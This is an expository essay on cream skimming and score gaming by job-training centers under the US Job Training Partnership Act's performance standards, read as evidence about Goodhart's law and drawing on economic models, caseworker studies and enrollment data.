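# Cream skimming under performance standards as evidence of proxy gaming

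## The job-training targets and why they reward choosing easy clients

Cream skimming means choosing clients by how well they will probably do afterwards instead of by how much the service would help them. A job-training agency can skim by accepting applicants who would soon have found a job without its help. If the agency's funding depends on how many former clients have jobs, skimming increases its funding.

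The best-studied example comes from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), a 1982 US federal law that paid for training and job-search help for poor people through local agencies called training centers. Each center worked under performance standards, which are target levels on measured outcomes, such as the share of clients in work after the program. Centers that reached the targets received money or recognition. The economists James Heckman and Jeffrey Smith and the public-policy scholar Carolyn Heinrich, with several colleagues, spent years studying how these standards affected the centers and their clients. People often cite this kind of cream skimming as a real-world case of Goodhart's law, though whether it is one depends partly on what one takes the law to claim.

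### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets, and each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". His 2018 encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, describes this as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. The popular version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

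These claims differ slightly. Goodhart's is about a relationship that holds until someone tries to exploit it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) stays close to his claim, defining a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

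Job training aims to raise clients' earnings, but the proxy measures only how much they earn. A center's average result is what its clients would have earned on average without the program, plus the average amount the program added. If centers serve similar clients, the first part is about equal everywhere, and a center with a higher score has added more. Once centers pick clients to raise their scores, a high score may mean only that a center enrolled people who would have earned more anyway. Cream skimming can break the link between scores and what centers add only if that link existed in the first place. If it was always weak, the right complaint is that officials chose a poor measure.

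Besides a broken measure, a full case requires that the centers acted to raise their scores and did so by choosing easy clients. They could also have worked harder or shifted the dates on which clients formally entered and left. The choice of clients must also have reduced something the program exists to produce, because gaming (raising the measure by means that do not serve the goal) does not always cause harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for the case in which the proxy stops carrying information about the goal while the goal continues to improve.

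### What the centers were paid for

JTPA was the largest federal training program for disadvantaged workers until July 2000, when the Workforce Investment Act replaced it but kept the basic structure of its performance standards. JTPA operated through more than 600 centers, most of which were the only provider of its services in their area. The centers offered classroom courses, subsidized training at private firms and help with job searches, often through contractors. Funding covered less than 3 percent of the eligible population each year, so the program always had to select whom to serve.

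The law said training was for people who "can benefit from" it and are "most in need" of it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that benefit and need are different things, so the two criteria could conflict. The act also required that the return on training be measured by participants' *increased* employment and earnings and their reduced dependence on welfare, wording that refers to what the program adds.

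The Department of Labor, which wrote the official measures, used levels instead. In 1987 the adult measures were the share of clients with a job on the day they left the program, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage of those with jobs, and the cost per job placement. From 1988 the department offered measures taken 13 weeks after exit, and after 1992 it dropped the cost measures and those taken on the day of exit. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, two of the editors of the book *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), stress that the scores were averages over everyone who left that year. A center earned nothing extra for helping more people. To get the best score, it would enroll a few very promising applicants and leave the rest of its budget unspent. Mississippi even paid part of its award money to centers that spent at least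 85 percent of their budgets.

A single national target would have favored centers in prosperous places, so the department adjusted it. For most measures, the department started with the 25th percentile of centers' results over the two preceding years, a level that about three in four centers could expect to meet. It then adjusted the target for each center using a regression, a statistical fit of past results to local conditions and client characteristics. Courty and Marschke give an example using the adult employment rate for 1987, when the national starting point was 62.4 percent. In their hypothetical center, 35 percent of clients are on welfare, 5.2 points above the national average. The formula lowers the target by 0.276 points for each of those points, or about 1.4 in all. Local unemployment is 0.8 points above average, which lowers the target by another half point.

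This adjustment lowers the target for a center that enrolls harder clients, but it only partly prevents cream skimming. For this measure, the only client characteristics in the formula were sex, race, disability and welfare receipt. A caseworker, the center employee who deals with applicants and influences who gets in, can also notice a recent job or a confident manner. If two women of the same race are both on welfare, the center's target is the same whichever one it enrolls, but its score may well differ. Some states evidently thought the adjustment too weak. In 1988, nine of the 16 states whose rules Courty and Marschke collected paid centers separately for enrolling groups such as high-school dropouts.

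The states also decided how to award money for performance, drawing on 6 percent of the federal funds. According to Heckman and colleagues, a successful center could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its regular budget. Among the centers for which Courty and Marschke report awards in 1987, the average award was 7 percent of budget and the highest was 57 percent. The rules varied a good deal between states. Georgia paid the entire award for meeting the standard and nothing extra for exceeding it, Illinois kept increasing the award until a center was 40 percent above the standard, and New Jersey ranked its centers against each other.

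Hardly any of the award money went to staff pay. In one survey of 30 centers, three administrators said that they used awards for salary bonuses. But award money came with fewer restrictions than the ordinary budget, and the clients a center served with it did not count toward its next score. Mayors also liked to advertise the awards, which were about the only precise public evidence that a manager was doing the job well. Individual caseworkers had much less at stake, because their colleagues' efforts counted as much as their own. In his account of front-line public workers, the political scientist Michael Lipsky suggests a different reason why caseworkers might skim.

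### Why officials did not measure gains

Measuring what the program added for each client would have been better, but it was hard to do. It requires knowing what would have happened to the same client without the program, which nobody can observe. Researchers estimate this from a comparison group, ideally one formed by lottery, and the work takes years. A manager might not learn until 1992 that the 1987 intake was badly chosen, too late to do much about it.

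Cost was another obstacle to measuring gains. Clerks can routinely count former clients with jobs once a system is set up, but estimating gains requires expensive analysts every time. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, add that a performance system can do some good and still not be worth what it costs. Estimates of gains also cause arguments. Experts dispute the statistical method unless a lottery decides who gets training, but a lottery requires politicians to defend turning people away at random.

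Comparing each client's earnings before and after training, as the Workforce Investment Act's system did for years, is a badly misleading shortcut. People tend to enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and much of the later recovery would have happened without the training.

Measuring earnings at 13 weeks also makes some successes look like failures. Training leads some people into further schooling, which is a good result, but they earn little while they are in school.

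### The model

Heckman and colleagues set out what a center would do under such a scheme if it pursued its aims consistently. Every applicant has two possible futures. $Y_1$ is the outcome level, what the person earns after going through the program. $Y_0$ is the untreated outcome, what the same person would have earned without it. The gain, which economists call the impact, is the difference:

$$\Delta = Y_1 - Y_0$$

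Training pays off over years, so the model adds up a person's gains over the whole working life, discounts the later ones at an interest rate $r$, and subtracts the cost $c$ of serving that person:

$$\sum_{a=0}^{A} \frac{\Delta_a}{(1+r)^a} - c$$

Here $a$ counts periods from the training period, and $A$ is the last period of life. A center with a fixed budget chooses how many people to serve, which ones, and how much to spend on each. In the simplest version, everyone costs the same. A center that cared only about gains would then rank applicants by this sum and serve them in that order until the money ran out. $Y_0$ on its own would not affect the ranking.

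Now add a performance standard. The model boils the official measures down to one, $M$, the mean of $Y_1$ among the center's clients in the first period after training. If $M$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the center receives a reward $R$. Write $\psi$ for the total discounted gain of the people it enrolls. The center then maximizes

$$U(\psi, R(M))$$

and weighs long-run gains against the reward. An applicant who wants to finish a high-school certificate and then take a two-year course becomes less attractive, because she will have little to show when the measurement comes. An applicant who will get a well-paid job a week or two sooner with the center's help, and will benefit in no other way, becomes more attractive.

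Because the reward enlarges the next period's budget, even a center that cares only about gains may have reason to skim. It gives up some gain now to train more people later. Other centers will make the same sacrifice and miss the target anyway. If enough of them do, the standards lower the total gain across the system, even if every center cares only about gains.

Policy writers often use "cream skimming" to mean enrolling people who would have done well anyway, that is, people with a high $Y_0$. Heckman and colleagues say a center skims when it chooses people because they will raise its measured performance, rather than for their expected long-run gain. Such a center selects people with a high $Y_1$ in the measurement period, whether $Y_1$ is high because $Y_0$ was high or because the program produced a quick gain.

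The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a short course puts a man with poor prospects into a job that lasts four months. He would not have done well without the course, but a center might take him for the score over somebody with a larger and slower gain. That is cream skimming only in the stricter sense. The reverse case is somebody headed for college, who will do well without the program but won't help a center whose clients must be employed at 13 weeks. Such cases are probably the minority. Heckman and colleagues note that among JTPA participants most of the variation in $Y_1$ is variation in $Y_0$, so the two definitions mostly pick out the same people. The stricter one is still more useful because it describes what the center is doing without assuming that anyone is worse off.

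### Six applicants for three places

A small example with invented numbers shows how much is left open. Six people, A to F, apply to a center with three places. Without training, they would earn 14, 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 thousand dollars the next year. They are identical on everything in the adjustment formula and cost the same to train. Each person's earnings gain from training in that year represents their long-run gain. The center wins its award if its clients' mean earnings that year reach 10 thousand dollars. The table, in thousands of dollars, compares enrolling A, B and C with enrolling D, E and F under different patterns of gains.

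| Gains of A, B, C, D, E, F | Mean outcome, A B C | Mean outcome, D E F | Total gain, A B C | Total gain, D E F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 12.7 | 7.7 | 2 | 11 |
| 4, 4, 3, 1, 1, 0 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 11 | 2 |

In every row, A, B and C meet the target and D, E and F miss it, so the measure always favors the same three people. How much the program loses by taking them depends entirely on who gains most from the training, which the score does not measure.

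When everyone gains 2, the choice of clients doesn't change the total gain. Much of the older literature on program evaluation assumed such a common gain, and Heckman and colleagues observe that skimming then does no harm to efficiency. But D, E and F, who are the "most in need", get nothing. In their 2011 chapter, Heckman and colleagues call the equity effects of this case very unattractive and the case itself empirically irrelevant.

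When the weakest applicants gain most, the center collects its award for adding a total of $2,000 when it could have added $11,000. Critics of performance standards usually have this case in mind. When the strongest applicants gain most, a center that tries to maximize its score enrolls the same people as one that tries to maximize gains, so the only remaining objection is the one about need.

A center that cares about gains as well as the award can choose a group other than A, B and C. In the second row, B, D and E would finish with 13, 9 and 8, a mean of exactly 10. The center would win the award with a total gain of 8, which is much nearer to 11 than to 2. Under a rule like Georgia's, that would be the sensible choice if outcomes were certain. Because they aren't, and one lost job would cause the center to miss the award, a careful manager would want some margin. Under a rule like Illinois's,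 each further step toward A, B and C would also have brought in more money. How much a center skims therefore depends on how the reward is structured as well as how large it is.

Actual gains from training may not fit any of these patterns. Heckman and colleagues show that if gains are unrelated to how people would do without training, the standard still reduces efficiency, because the center passes over some people with large gains in favor of people with high earnings. If the two are positively but only loosely related, the loss should be fairly small.

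These comparisons all assume a center that would choose purely by gains if nobody scored it. But staff may have what Heckman and colleagues call a "social worker mentality" and prefer the applicants with the lowest untreated outcomes, whether or not training does much for them. In the case shown in the table's last row, such caseworkers would enroll D, E and F if left alone, adding 2 thousand dollars. The performance standard gives them a reason to enroll A, B and C instead, which adds 11 thousand. The standard then raises efficiency even though it is a crude measure of the wrong quantity, but it does so at the expense of the people the staff wanted to help. This happens only if staff favor the poorest applicants and those applicants gain the least. Heckman and colleagues point to earlier studies of JTPA that suggest both, and they treat the net effect of the standards on efficiency as an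 empirical question.

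## What front-line workers do: Lipsky's account and studies of caseworkers

The effect of a performance standard depends partly on whom caseworkers would have picked without it. Lipsky's work is the usual starting point because it explains why people who took a job to help others might turn away those who need the most help. Two later studies of JTPA caseworkers, one in Texas and one in Illinois, suggest opposite conclusions.

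### Lipsky's argument

In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) called police officers, teachers and lower-court judges street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal with citizens all day, have considerable discretion and can seriously affect those citizens' lives. They have too little time and information, and the public expects contradictory things of them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) he extended the theory to welfare offices, legal aid and other services.

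Lipsky argues that because public services are mostly free, more people want them than can have them, and a better service attracts still more people. An agency with a bigger budget therefore tends to serve more clients at the same quality. Lipsky compares this to expanding the Long Island Expressway, which lets more people drive to New York under equally stressful conditions. Workers always have to ration services, and they can do so largely as they see fit because supervisors rarely watch them at work and no rule covers every case.

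Official goals give these workers little guidance. Welfare offices are supposed both to support poor people and to reduce their dependence on support, and legislators often leave such conflicts for others to settle. Results are also hard to judge. Lipsky gives the example of a job-training program that places 40 percent of its trainees in work. That could be an excellent result if the trainees were hard to employ, or a poor one if the program had "creamed" its applicants. To tell which, one would need to know how the trainees would have done without the program. Agencies still want something to report, so they count what is easy to count, and their workers gradually shift toward whatever raises the count.

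Lipsky argued that workers with more clients than they can handle often engage in creaming, choosing those who seem "most likely to succeed in terms of bureaucratic success criteria" (quoted in Stephen Eide's *How to Segment Social Services*). He expected this to happen even where the rules demand equal chances for everyone or policy favors clients with poor prospects.

Lipsky built the theory from his own and other researchers' observations of many services. He did not compare agencies that had targets with agencies that lacked them, or count the clients whom workers passed over. He says he is describing central tendencies and that readers will recognize exceptions. His book is therefore good evidence that the pressures exist and that workers find ways to cope, but much weaker evidence on how often they cope by creaming. His original cases also differ from job training. The 1969 essay describes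 street-level bureaucrats as "not free to determine who their clienteles will be". That is true of a judge and mostly true of a teacher, but a JTPA caseworker often had several applicants for every place.

### Whether scarcity is enough

Eide points out that critics of creaming explain it in two ways: as triage, in which overloaded workers put their effort where it seems most likely to succeed, or as an attempt by workers to improve their numbers. The distinction matters for Goodhart's law because if workers would cream just as much without a target, the target didn't cause the creaming.

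Lipsky's account draws on both explanations. Scarcity means that a worker has to turn somebody away, but it doesn't determine whom. A worker with ten places and forty applicants could take the neediest, the first in line or the most polite. Workers need a further reason to choose the applicants most likely to succeed. In Lipsky's sentence that reason is "bureaucratic success criteria", which sounds a lot like a measure. The criteria needn't carry a financial reward, though. Some workers like to see their clients do well, and others want an easier week. Scarcity could therefore lead to creaming without any formal target if workers have a preference like these. Workers who prefer to help the worst off will respond to scarcity by choosing the neediest applicants instead.

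One of Lipsky's examples comes from the sociologist Peter Blau, who studied a state employment agency in the 1950s. According to Lipsky, when the agency's superiors began to judge it by its placement rate, its counselors shifted their attention to the people who were easiest to place. The counselors were presumably about as busy before the change as after it, so the new measure is a likelier cause than their workload.

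The other example is drug treatment centers, which Lipsky discusses in *Rationing Services*, a chapter of the book's 2010 edition. When there were few centers, they could require clients to live in and follow strict rules. In the early 1970s, new funding multiplied the centers just as the number of drug users began to fall. The centers then started to accept people they would earlier have judged too difficult to help. Lipsky mentions no outcome target, so a surplus of applicants seems to have been enough to make the centers selective. They may also have had a clinical reason, since staff thought a client's commitment was critical to treatment.

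Competition for funds, which depended on having enough clients, changed the centers' behavior. It gave them a reason to take harder cases and to relax their attendance rules, so that someone who didn't really live at a center could occupy a bed on paper. Pressure to show high numbers evidently does not always lead to creaming, because an agency measured by headcount gains by taking almost anyone.

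### The caseworkers of Corpus Christi

Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, looked for cream skimming at the JTPA center in Corpus Christi, Texas, where they had data on everyone who applied over two years. They used results from the national JTPA experiment to predict each applicant's earnings in the 18 months after going through the program and the applicant's discounted lifetime gain from it. They then examined how each prediction affected the applicant's chance of acceptance. Because caseworkers largely control the step from application to acceptance, Heckman and colleagues consider this the cleanest measure of cream skimming in the studies they reviewed.

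The caseworkers strongly favored applicants with low predicted earnings, the opposite of what cream skimming would produce. They showed only a weak preference for applicants with large predicted gains. Heckman, Smith and Taber conclude that concerns about cream skimming in JTPA may be exaggerated, and that the performance standards may instead have counteracted the caseworkers' own sympathies.

This is a problem for the simple account in which targets drive staff toward the best applicants. But it doesn't show that the standards had no effect in Corpus Christi. The center worked under them throughout, so the study has no record of whom the caseworkers would have accepted without them, and they might have chosen even weaker applicants. Clients also counted toward the center's score only from enrollment, which came after acceptance, so a caseworker could accept a hard case without yet putting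 the score at risk. The researchers also warn against generalizing from a single center, because JTPA's centers differed so much.

### Why staff rarely pick the people who gain most

The caseworkers may have shown only a weak preference for large gains because they couldn't tell who would gain, rather than because they were indifferent. Heckman and colleagues note that all the available studies suggest future gains are difficult to forecast, and a caseworker has much less information than an economist with data from an experiment. In *Screening (and Creaming?) Applicants to Job Training Programs*, Stephen Bell and Larry Orr (2002) examined staff judgments in a scheme that trained mothers on welfare as home health aides. Staff predicted fairly well who would do well afterwards, but poorly who would gain from the training.

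The pattern makes sense given what caseworkers see. A caseworker enrolls a man and hears a few months later that he has a job, but she never learns whether he would have found one without her help. After ten years, she may be an excellent judge of who is employable and still have had no practice judging how much the program helps each person.

An instruction to select the people who will gain most would therefore be hard to follow. A conscientious caseworker would probably accept the people who look likely to succeed, because she is good at predicting that, and sincerely believe that they will benefit. In the records this would look much like cream skimming, even if she never considered the score. Other caseworkers might select by need instead, as the ones in Corpus Christi perhaps did. If nobody can predict gains at all, a lottery among the applicants would be about as efficient as either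 approach.

The same difficulty weakens one defense of creaming. Eide argues that improving broken lives is hard and resources are limited, so it is understandable for agencies to give priority to the people with the best chance of success. But this gets the most from a budget only if those people also gain the most from the services, and staff can't easily tell whether they do. Eide also argues that, in fairness, people who are already making an effort deserve services designed for them. Evidence about who gains most can't settle that argument because it doesn't depend on gains.

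### Cook County and its contracts

In her chapter of the 2011 book, Heinrich describes a JTPA agency in Cook County, Illinois, that left most of the work to contractors and passed its targets on to them. When the agency awarded contracts, it gave the most weight to the job placement rate that a contractor promised, the cost per placement and the average starting wage, and it also considered the contractor's results from the previous year. According to Heckman and colleagues, the agency demanded much better results from its contractors than the state demanded from the agency, which protected it if some of them fell short. Heinrich found that the 13-week measures did not appear in the contracts until 1992, and then in fewer than a quarter of them.

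At one contractor, two caseworkers chose 50 participants from 221 applicants. Heinrich watched them at work, interviewed them and read their case records. In a simulation, she also gave them the files of 50 real applicants and told them to assume that every kind of training was available. She could then compare their simulated choices with their actual ones.

When choosing among the files, the caseworkers tended to favor applicants with less education, and an applicant's estimated chance of finding a job made no significant difference. This fits what they told Heinrich, which was that they believed they could do more for people with less schooling and that the target placement rate and cost figure she had supplied hadn't influenced them. "I work with the person, not the money," one wrote. But they weren't applying a common formula. Heinrich reports that 12 of their 25 selections were the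 same. If each picked 25 of the 50 files, two people choosing at random would have agreed about as often.

Their real selections looked different. Heinrich used 12 recorded characteristics, such as age, schooling and work history, to estimate each applicant's chance of ending up in a job. This estimate helped to predict whom the caseworkers had selected. Her coefficient of 6.4 implies that an applicant whose estimated chance was ten percentage points higher had nearly twice the odds of being selected.

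That figure deserves less weight than its size suggests. It comes from only 46 applicants. Both steps of the calculation use the same 12 characteristics, so the estimated chance of a job adds no new information to the second step, and the result depends on the shape of the curve that the method fits. Employment also came after selection, so if the contractor helped its participants find work, the people it selected would have had better job outcomes even if nobody had skimmed. Heinrich writes only that direct cream skimming "might have been occurring".

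Heinrich's observations are more persuasive. In an especially clear case of cream skimming, an intake worker enrolled a man who had been laid off from a skilled, well-paid job and hoped to be called back. The worker expected an easy placement and put him down for help with his job search. His old employer did call him back, and the contractor got credit for placing him. One of the two caseworkers had remarked at a meeting that he was thinking "numbers, numbers, numbers". When Heinrich asked him about this later, he explained that the placement rate affected whether his organization would get comparable funding the next year.

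The caseworkers may still have been honest when they said they ignored the targets. The contractor's director decided how many places of each kind to offer before the caseworkers met any applicants. One caseworker described being told to fill five on-the-job training places with positions paying $8 an hour. Caseworkers often found a particular job first and then looked for someone to suit it, and about a fifth of the 110 applicants who answered a survey had discussed specific openings with staff during screening. A caseworker looking for a good match for an $8-an-hour job will tend to choose employable people whether or not she cares about the placement rate. Heinrich suspects that the standards affected selection more through these higher-level decisions than through the caseworkers' own calculations.

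### Stated preferences and conduct

The caseworkers chose differently on paper than in practice, which is a reason for caution about survey experiments that ask front-line workers to choose between imaginary clients. In one such experiment, *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?* (2018), Sebastian Jilke and Lars Tummers gave a national sample of US teachers varying descriptions of students and asked whom they would help. Need had the strongest influence, with teachers giving priority to students who had low grades or belonged to minority groups. Hard work counted for less, and a student's likelihood of success had no detectable effect.

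Taken alone, this would count against Lipsky, but such experiments are probably a fair guide to whom workers would like to help and a poor one to what they do when their funding depends on results. A teacher loses nothing if an imaginary student fails, and the Cook County caseworkers also favored the less educated when they chose from files and nothing depended on the result. Blau's employment counselors, as Heinrich recounts, said they got satisfaction from helping those most in need, but most favored "strivers" when they chose real clients.

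### Do the contracts explain the difference?

The contracts are a plausible reason why caseworkers in Cook County and Corpus Christi seem to have behaved differently. In a large center, one caseworker's choices hardly affect the overall score. At the Cook County contractor, two people made all the selections, and the organization's next contract depended partly on the placement rate they produced. Heinrich's review of earlier JTPA studies also fits this explanation. It found that state and local agencies tended to discourage services to hard-to-serve applicants if their policies stressed exceeding the standards at low cost.

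Two places are too few to settle the question, especially when they differ in other ways. Heckman and colleagues describe the Cook County center as unusually technocratic, so it may have hired or trained a different sort of caseworker. The Texas study also measured predicted earnings over 18 months, while the Illinois study measured the chance of a job.

The simulation comes closest to a test, since the same two caseworkers chose with and without the pressure of the contract. But they normally met an applicant about four times before deciding, and treated punctuality and kept appointments as signs of commitment. The files couldn't convey much of this, so the caseworkers may have chosen differently because they knew less. Commitment is also an ambiguous sign, because somebody who turns up on time for four meetings may get more out of a course or may be the kind of person who would soon have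 found work without one. A better test would compare contractors whose contracts changed in 1992 with those on the old terms, to see whether only the first group began to choose different applicants.

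## What enrollment records show about who was let in

The two caseworker studies cover one center and one contractor, while enrollment records and surveys cover thousands of people. But enrolling in JTPA required both the center and the client to agree, so a record of who enrolled doesn't show whether the center turned the others away or they chose not to enroll.

### Trainees against everyone eligible

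The simplest test compares the people who enrolled with everyone who was eligible. Kathryn Anderson, Richard Burkhauser and Jennie Raymond (1993) did this for Tennessee, using the state's 1987 enrollees and a sample of eligible residents from a national household survey. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, summarize their finding that the job placement rate was 70.7 percent and would have been 61.6 percent if eligible people had taken part at random. The national starting point for the target was 62.4 percent, so a nine-point gap could easily decide whether a center got its award.

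But random participation is an odd benchmark, because most eligible people never tried to get in. Fewer than 5 percent took part in a given year. The eligibility rules covered many working poor people with steady jobs and many others who weren't looking for work, and neither group had much reason to apply. Because people who don't want a job are hard to place, random participation would have lowered the placement rate even if every center had taken its applicants in order of arrival. The nine-point difference reflects both the centers' choices and the clients' own, and the comparison can't separate them.

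### Five steps to enrollment

Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, try to separate them by splitting participation into five steps. A person has to be eligible, know about the program, apply, win acceptance and formally enroll. For somebody with characteristics $x$, the chance of taking part is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the person has passed all the earlier ones:

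$$\Pr(\text{takes part}) = \Pr(\text{eligible}) \times \Pr(\text{aware}) \times \Pr(\text{applies}) \times \Pr(\text{accepted}) \times \Pr(\text{enrolls})$$

Staff have no control over the first factor and very little over the second, so group differences that arise from those factors can't be cream skimming. A characteristic can also raise one factor and lower another, and comparing trainees with all eligible people would miss this.

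Heckman and Smith used a national survey to measure eligibility. For the later steps, they used data from the Corpus Christi, Fort Wayne, Jersey City, and Providence centers in the National JTPA Study, the federal experiment that assigned accepted applicants by lottery. They had no separate records of applications, so they treated application and acceptance as one step.

Much of the sorting happened before anyone met a caseworker. Eligibility depended mainly on family income over the previous six months, so a skilled worker could qualify after a few months without a job. Most eligible people outside the program had never heard of it, and only 13 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women knew of it and realized they qualified. Receiving food stamps raised awareness by 16 percentage points among men and 13 among women, probably because food stamp offices told people about training. A center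 trying to skim would have been unlikely to advertise at those offices.

A gap in acceptance by schooling can look like skimming even when much of it arises before anyone applies. Eligible adults with less than ten years of school were less likely to reach acceptance than high-school graduates. Not knowing about the program accounted for about three quarters of that gap among women but only a third among men. The rest of the men's gap arose at application and acceptance, which mix applicants' choices with the staff's.

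At that combined step, recent work history mattered most. Unemployed people were the most likely to get in, and men who had just lost a job or had just started looking again were more likely to get in than men unemployed for more than six months. This could be skimming, since people who worked recently are easier to place. It could also mean that people who had just lost a job were using JTPA as another way to look for work.

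### Why enrollment is the telling step

A center had the most reason to be selective at enrollment, because only enrolled clients counted toward its score. It also had considerable freedom over whether and when to enroll someone it had accepted. Everyone at this step had already applied and taken the center's tests, so differences in interest in the program should matter less than at earlier steps.

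An accepted applicant might not enroll because they found a job, fell ill or disliked the course on offer. Heckman and Smith therefore treat higher enrollment among people with good prospects as consistent with cream skimming, but not proof of it. If these people are less likely to enroll, they conclude that skimming is not the main influence, though some may still occur.

The strongest evidence they found is a difference between centers. The table shows which services each center recommended to its accepted applicants and how likely adults were to enroll compared with similar adults in Corpus Christi.

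| Center | Classroom training | Subsidized job | Other services | Enrollment of men, in points | Enrollment of women, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus Christi | 34% | 52% | 14% | – | – |
| Fort Wayne | 6% | 66% | 27% | −16 | −23 |
| Jersey City | 46% | 36% | 18% | −27 | −29 |
| Providence | 32% | 13% | 55% | +9 | −12 |

Heckman and Smith explain these differences by the type of service. Centers usually enrolled classroom trainees once they started attending. For subsidized jobs or job-search help, a center could wait and enroll only the people an employer had agreed to hire. Corpus Christi's high enrollment fits this explanation because, they write, it offered mainly classroom training.

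The paper's figures don't support this explanation. Corpus Christi recommended subsidized jobs more often than classes. Jersey City recommended classes more often than any other center and enrolled the smallest share of comparable applicants. Only Fort Wayne clearly fits the explanation, and with just four centers, even a perfect fit would have been weak evidence.

The evidence on individual clients is also mixed. Women on food stamps were 5 percentage points less likely to enroll than other accepted women, and young men who had never worked were 13 points less likely than young men with jobs. Skimming would produce both results. But years of schooling, an obvious basis for skimming, made no clear difference in any group. Adults with family incomes above $15,000 were considerably more likely to enroll than the poorest, but this may be because they could afford to attend, since JTPA rarely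 paid trainees anything to live on.

Heckman and Smith call this evidence "suggestive, but not definitive" and conclude that there is only modest evidence of skimming. Other accounts of the same research use stronger wording. Heckman and Smith (2003), in *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program*, reported evidence consistent with skimming, "particularly at the stage of program enrollment", and the introduction to the 2011 book calls cream skimming "an important feature" of JTPA. The estimates better support the chapter's more cautious wording.

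This method might also miss skimming because all the states with centers in the experiment used the federal formula that adjusted targets for client characteristics. If the formula worked, a center gained nothing by selecting people on the characteristics it included, several of which Heckman and Smith tested. A caseworker looking for an advantage would have selected on something the formula left out. Centers also answered to local politicians and community groups. Three of the four centers underserved whichever racial or ethnic group was the local majority, which looks more like a response to political pressure than an attempt to raise the score.

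### Did stronger incentives change who got in?

A better way to isolate the centers' behavior is to compare places where the incentives differed. *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting* (Cragg 1995), an early version of a 1997 article, does this with states. Some states required a center to pass more standards than others did before it could win an award, which Cragg treats as a stronger incentive. Some also let centers that narrowly missed a target appeal on the grounds that their clients or the local economy had been unusually difficult. If the standards caused skimming, people with good prospects should have had a relatively better chance of enrolling where incentives were strong and centers could not appeal.

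Cragg measured prospects by work experience, defined as the share of time since leaving school that a person had spent in a job. This was a good choice because the federal formula left out work experience, so any skimming he found would be within groups that the formula treated as equal. His data came from a national survey of young people that recorded their jobs in detail and included 467 cases of training under JTPA or its predecessor, the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA).

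Cragg then calculated enrollment chances for a person who had worked 10 percent of the time and another who had worked 60 percent. In states with low unemployment and no appeals, the less experienced person was 2.8 times as likely to enroll where incentives were weak and 2.3 times as likely where they were strong. Both ratios are high probably because people with steady work seldom apply. Cragg calls the drop between them cream skimming. In states that allowed appeals, the ratio rose from 2.9 under weak incentives to 3.3 under strong ones.

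These figures are uncertain. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (Cragg 1993) reports estimates alongside the same simulated ratios, and in them the effect of stronger incentives on the selection of experienced people has a t-statistic of 0.27. Researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. The effect of appeals is much clearer, with a t-statistic of about 3, and is in the direction Cragg expected. But when he ran the same test on the CETA years, before there were any performance rewards, the states that later allowed appeals already showed a similar pattern of selection, so something else about those states may explain it.

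Cragg also found no significant change in average selection between CETA and JTPA, which weakens the view that the standards created skimming. Barnow and Smith argue that nothing in the literature shows skimming would have been absent without the federal standards, since local politics might have encouraged it anyway.

Cragg also examined whether skimming did harm. Under JTPA, annual earnings rose by about $2,100 more for inexperienced trainees than for experienced ones, so he concluded that centers were favoring people who gained less. But he relied on the misleading comparison of earnings before and after training, in which someone with no prior earnings cannot show a loss. He also estimated that earnings grew more in states with stronger incentives, enough to outweigh the loss from skimming, though that difference was not statistically significant.

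Other studies of the incentives themselves give mixed results. According to Barnow and Smith, Katherine Dickinson and colleagues (1988) found that agencies served fewer welfare recipients when their contracts set higher wage requirements. Contrary to the Dickinson team's expectations, paying contractors by performance was associated with more service to minority groups. Pascal Courty, Do Han Kim and Gerald Marschke studied enrollment incentives in *Curbing Cream Skimming* (2011). Heckman and Smith cite that paper as an example of research that can show definitively that caseworkers respond to incentives, which their own method can't do. They also credit it with suggesting that the adjustment formula reduced the incentive to skim.

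### Choosing when a client counts

A center could also improve its score without turning anyone away. Suppose it helps ten people look for work and six of them find jobs. If it enrolls all ten at the start, its placement rate is 60 percent. If it waits and enrolls only the six, the rate is 100 percent, though it has helped the same people in the same way.

Barnow and Smith describe JTPA centers that gave job-search help to people without enrolling them, then enrolled those who found work, counted them as placements and closed their files in quick succession. James Kemple, Fred Doolittle and John Wallace (1993) interviewed people whom centers in the national experiment had accepted but never enrolled. Of these, 53 percent had received services anyway, most often a referral to an employer who might take them on for subsidized training. Some may have dropped out by choice, but none counted against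 a center. In 1992 the Department of Labor changed the rules so that anyone who received a substantive service counted.

Choosing when to record a client's exit was just as useful to the centers. A client who never formally left could never count as a failure, and auditors of CETA had found people still enrolled two or three years after their last contact with the program. Under JTPA, the department let centers keep inactive clients enrolled for no more than 90 days. Courty and Marschke, in a series of papers ending in 2004, examined when the centers in the national experiment recorded exits. Clients who had a job when their services ended tended to leave the program at once. For those without a job, exits bunched at the end of the 90 days, which gave them as long as possible to find one.

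Centers could also time releases around the end of the program year, on June 30. In a state that paid nothing extra for exceeding the standard, a center that was well ahead in June could release unemployed clients until it was barely above the standard. It still got its award, and it started the next year with fewer clients who were likely to count as failures.

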